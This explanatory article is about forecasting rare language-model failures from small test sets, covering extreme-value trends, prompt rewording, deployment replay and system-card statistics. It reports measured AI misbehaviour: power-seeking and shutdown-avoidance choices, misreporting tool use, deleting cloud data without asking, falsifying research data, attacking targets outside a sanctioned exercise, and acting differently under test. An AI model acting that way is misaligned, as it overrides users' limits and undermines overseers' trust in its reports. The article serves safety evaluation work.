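$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

and the tester can fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores by ordinary least squares. Then $k = -1/a$ and $C = e^{b/a}$.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Going from one prompt in 100 to one in 1,000 moves the exponent from −6 to −4, a third of the way to zero. Under the law, each further tenfold increase in rarity moves the exponent a third of the remaining way to zero.

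| Prompts | Cut-off as a power of ten | Cut-off | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | −6 | 0.000001 | Test |
| Top 0.1% | −4 | 0.0001 | Test |
| Top 0.01% | −2.67 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| Top 0.001% | −1.78 | 0.017 | Forecast |

The worst prompt in the test failed about once in 10,000 responses, and the worst of 100,000 prompts is forecast to fail about once in 60. A straight line through the exponents themselves (−6, −4, −2, 0) would have predicted certain failure at the top 0.001%. With the double logarithm, the forecast can approach 100% but never exceed it.

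Small errors in the test can still change the forecast a lot. If the cut-off for the top 0.1% were 3 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for the top 0.001% would be 0.0027, about six times lower. Fitting the trend to ten prompts makes it less dependent on any one of them, but ten is still a small number.

The law comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the distribution of a large sample's maximum approaches one of three families, and the method assumes the one called Gumbel. The researchers support this choice by analogy with how a model's prediction error falls with more training, but the analogy doesn't prove it. The fitted line also has no upper limit, so it predicts that some prompt will fail nearly every time if the product receives enough prompts. If every prompt's failure probability were in fact below 1%,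 the forecast would eventually be too high.

### Three measures of risk

Testers can use the same trend to forecast three quantities. The first is the worst-prompt risk, which is the highest failure probability among $n$ prompts. Its forecast is $Q(n)$. The second is the share of prompts with a failure probability above some threshold $\tau$, such as 50%. Its forecast is $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of prompts at which $Q(n) = \tau$.

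The total risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of $n$ prompts once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-p(x_i)\big)$$

To forecast failures at deployment scale, the tester draws failure probabilities at random. The probabilities for ordinary prompts come from the test values, and those for prompts more likely to fail than any in the test come from the fitted trend.

The total risk can be substantial even if no single prompt is very dangerous. Suppose the law in the example holds throughout the top 1% of prompts and the rest never cause a failure. The average failure rate is then about 1.3 in a million, and 100,000 prompts have about a 12% chance of producing at least one failure. Nearly two-thirds of the expected failures come from the worst 1 in 10,000 prompts, and a test of 1,000 prompts has less than a 10% chance of including any of those. The average failure rate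 over the test prompts would therefore usually be lower than the true average.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

The main experiments used 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each, which is the model before it was trained as an assistant. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, and compared the forecasts with the measured values.

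They also tried a simpler method called a log-normal fit, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and estimates the tail from that curve. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the estimate is off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | What counted as a failure | Trend in the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-prompt risk | One fixed text | 1.7 | 2.4 |
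| Share above a threshold | A keyword at a fixed position | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Total risk | One fixed text | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For worst-prompt risk, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000. A tester with one test set can't tell whether its forecast is roughly right or badly wrong. Larger tests reduced the average error, from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 prompts to 1.3 with 1,000.

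The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. According to the paper, an unbiased method would be too low half the time. But the worst of $n$ prompts exceeds $Q(n)$ about 63% of the time, so even a forecast of exactly $Q(n)$ would be too low that often. The 34% rate therefore suggests that the fitted trend runs fairly high, which is better for a safety test than running low.

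The researchers also used the forecasts to decide whether to generate attack prompts with a cheap model that could write many or an expensive model that wrote better ones. The choice based on the forecasts was correct in 63% of 223 settings, against 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, it was correct 79% of the time.

### Fixed text as a stand-in for failure

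Most of these experiments used teacher forcing to measure the probability of one particular sentence containing a harmful answer, or of a keyword within that sentence. This leaves out every other wording of the answer, and the prompts most likely to produce the chosen sentence may not be the ones most likely to produce some harmful answer. A good forecast for the sentence is therefore only indirect evidence about failures in general.

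A smaller experiment addressed this question more directly. The researchers sampled 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each prompt, or 500 when failures were very rare, and counted a response as a failure if it contained the keyword. Forecasts of the highest failure probability in sets of up to 10,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Using the highest failure probability in the test as the forecast would have been off by a factor of three. When the highest failure probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set, the forecast exceeded 50% three-quarters of the time.

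Those errors look much smaller than the ones in the table partly because there was less room for error. With 100 responses, the lowest nonzero failure rate the tester can record is 1%, but the probability of a fixed sentence can be many orders of magnitude lower.

Repeated sampling also overstates the failure rates of the highest-ranked prompts. Suppose every prompt fails exactly 1% of the time, and the tester draws 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The highest-ranked prompt will usually show five or six failures, and the forecast will extrapolate from differences that are due entirely to chance. Drawing new responses to the top prompts would show that they fail about 1% of the time too.

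Forecasting doesn't necessarily save responses. A test of 1,000 prompts with 100 responses each uses 100,000 responses, enough to answer 100,000 different prompts once. If the tester has that many prompts, answering each one once gives an estimate of the average failure rate without assuming any law. Forecasting is more useful when prompts are scarce or when the tester can estimate each prompt's failure probability with little compute. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* both propose using their own estimates as inputs for such forecasts.

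### Ordinary instructions and other agents

The method also worked on prompts not designed as attacks. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet 107 two-option questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself. The failure probability was the probability of choosing that option. Forecasts of this probability under the worst system prompt were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. The errors rose to 14 and 18 points on questions where no test prompt had pushed the probability above 50%, which are the ones a developer would most want to forecast. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it would do in an open-ended task.

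*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecasting method to agents that are not language models. It also trains the agents so that a small set of tasks better predicts the worst case in a larger set.

### Failures beyond the visible tail

The forecast assumes that the ten worst test prompts come from the same tail as the worst prompts in deployment. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains an unusual phrase that always causes a failure, and all other prompts follow the law in the example. About nine out of ten tests with 1,000 prompts will not include the phrase. The tester will then have no data that reveals the problem and will forecast a worst-prompt risk of 0.017 for 100,000 prompts, even though about ten of them will contain the phrase and fail.

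The experiments are a mild test of this assumption, because one model wrote all the prompts for each question from one set of instructions, and prompts from real users vary more. The forecasts also covered at most 500,000 prompts, while a popular product may receive billions. The researchers expect the trend to continue that far, but checking would have taken more prompts than they had the resources to generate.

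They did not study what happens when the prompts change after release. If a kind of prompt that fails 10% of the time makes up 1 in 100,000 test prompts, it adds one in a million to the average failure rate. If someone posts it online and it becomes 100 times as common, it adds one in 10,000. The original test could not have predicted this increase, however precise it was.

### Rewording the same request

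Even prompts that ask for the same thing can have very different failure probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used Grok 3 to write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without instructing it to get around refusals. The researchers estimated the failure probability of each version by importance sampling. For 100 of the requests, they also used ordinary sampling to draw 100 responses to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate.

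| | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of one request, original wording | 0.9 in a million | 0.1 in a million | 200 in a million |
| The same request, worst of 25 rewordings | 19% | 28% | 45% |
| Requests with any failure in 100 responses, original wording | 5% | 11% | 17% |
| Requests with any failure in 100 responses, worst rewording | 31% | 61% | 64% |

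The lowest estimates may be far off because of the problems with importance sampling described earlier, but the last two rows come from ordinary samples and show the same effect. The rows show the worst of 25 versions, so a typical rewording changes the probability less. Some rewordings also left out part of the harmful aim, which makes compliance more likely and less serious. Still, a benchmark with one wording per request can seriously understate how often a model will comply when people ask in their own words.

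The researchers then tested whether estimates for some prompts predict the risk from others. Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of prompts whose failure probability is at most $\tau$. The chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n$$

The researchers divided the 7,725 rewordings at random, used 30% to estimate $F$, and predicted the worst-prompt risk for the other 70%. The predictions matched the observed risk well.

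This was easier than forecasting a deployment. A random split puts an average of seven or eight rewordings of each request in the test set, so nearly all the "unseen" prompts were new wordings of requests already tested. Keeping all versions of a request on the same side of the split would have made the prediction harder. The calculation also used the observed values of $F$ with no fitted tail, so it gives zero chance of a prompt with a higher failure probability than any in the test. Those are the prompts for which a developer would most need a forecast.

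### Replaying past conversations

A developer with an existing product can test a new model on real prompts instead of invented ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model write the next response. A second model grades the responses, and the share with a given fault is the forecast of that fault's rate after release. Once the model is released, the same grader measures the rate in real conversations.

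OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team filed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the release. It revised them afterwards, when it had improved the simulation but had not yet looked at the real rates. Across several releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5.

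The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 also failed to beat a simple baseline, which assumes that each fault will be as common as it was in the previous model. Replaying conversations gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was no better. Williams and colleagues point out that its forecasts were better for 8 of the 11 faults whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours their method, because a forecast of no change must do badly on faults selected for having changed, and nobody knows before release which faults those will be. Unlike the baseline, replays can show that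 a fault is about to become more common. Across the releases studied, they correctly predicted the direction of changes of at least 1.5 times 84% of the time.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The prompts were then the right ones, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation, for example from web searches that behaved differently. The simulation was the main cause of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the change in users' prompts between releases would have caused at most about a 2.5-fold error. This result is encouraging for forecasts that assume a stable population of prompts, but it applies to successive versions of one chatbot. A new tool or a new kind of user could change the prompts much more.

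Older prompts give a rough idea of how much a larger shift between test and deployment worsens forecasts. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used five OpenAI models to replay about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by at most a factor of 11 in 95% of cases. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six faults most closely tied to agents and tools, which the old conversations rarely involve, though a few extreme misses may account for much of that figure. An outside tester needs only text access to a model to use this approach, but the forecasts are cruder.

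Agents are also harder to replay because their actions can change real files and services, so OpenAI has another model imitate the tools. A judge compared real and simulated runs. When the imitating model could see the original conversation, a copy of the code and examples of past tool responses, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without this information, the figure was 11.6%.

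Replaying conversations gives the tester realistic prompts but doesn't improve test resolution, as Eshra and colleagues also note. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to cause trouble and then correcting for the selection, as in importance sampling. But this won't find a new failure if nothing in the old conversations triggers it.

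### Rare failures in a system card

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes a replay of 54,218 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's. The 95% intervals for these rates are roughly 0.04% to 0.09% for Astra and 0.11% to 0.17% for Sol, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

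The absolute rates are less certain. Astra's 34 flags are about 1 in 1,600 tasks, a rate that false alarms alone could produce. Neither model received a flag at the highest severity level, which covers actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. By the rule of three, the true rate of such actions could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000 tasks, or higher if the monitor misses some cases. OpenAI also cautions that its staff's tasks differ from those of outside customers.

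Most of the card's other safety tests use deliberately difficult prompts, and according to the card, their error rates do not represent ordinary use. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. These results are therefore better for comparing models than for forecasting how often a user will see a failure.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran one simulated research task 10,000 times with Astra. The model falsified data in 17 runs, or 0.17%, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had a 16% chance of seeing any falsification. Apollo also ran the task 20,000 times with an explanation in the prompt of the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and Astra never falsified anything. The 95% upper bound on the falsification rate with that prompt is 0.015%, less than a tenth of the rate with the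 original prompt.

The UK's AI Security Institute saw a similar effect in simulated hacking exercises. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Adding a rule changes a prompt more than rewording it does, but a tester who tried only the stricter version would have reported a rate 30 times lower than one who tried only the other.
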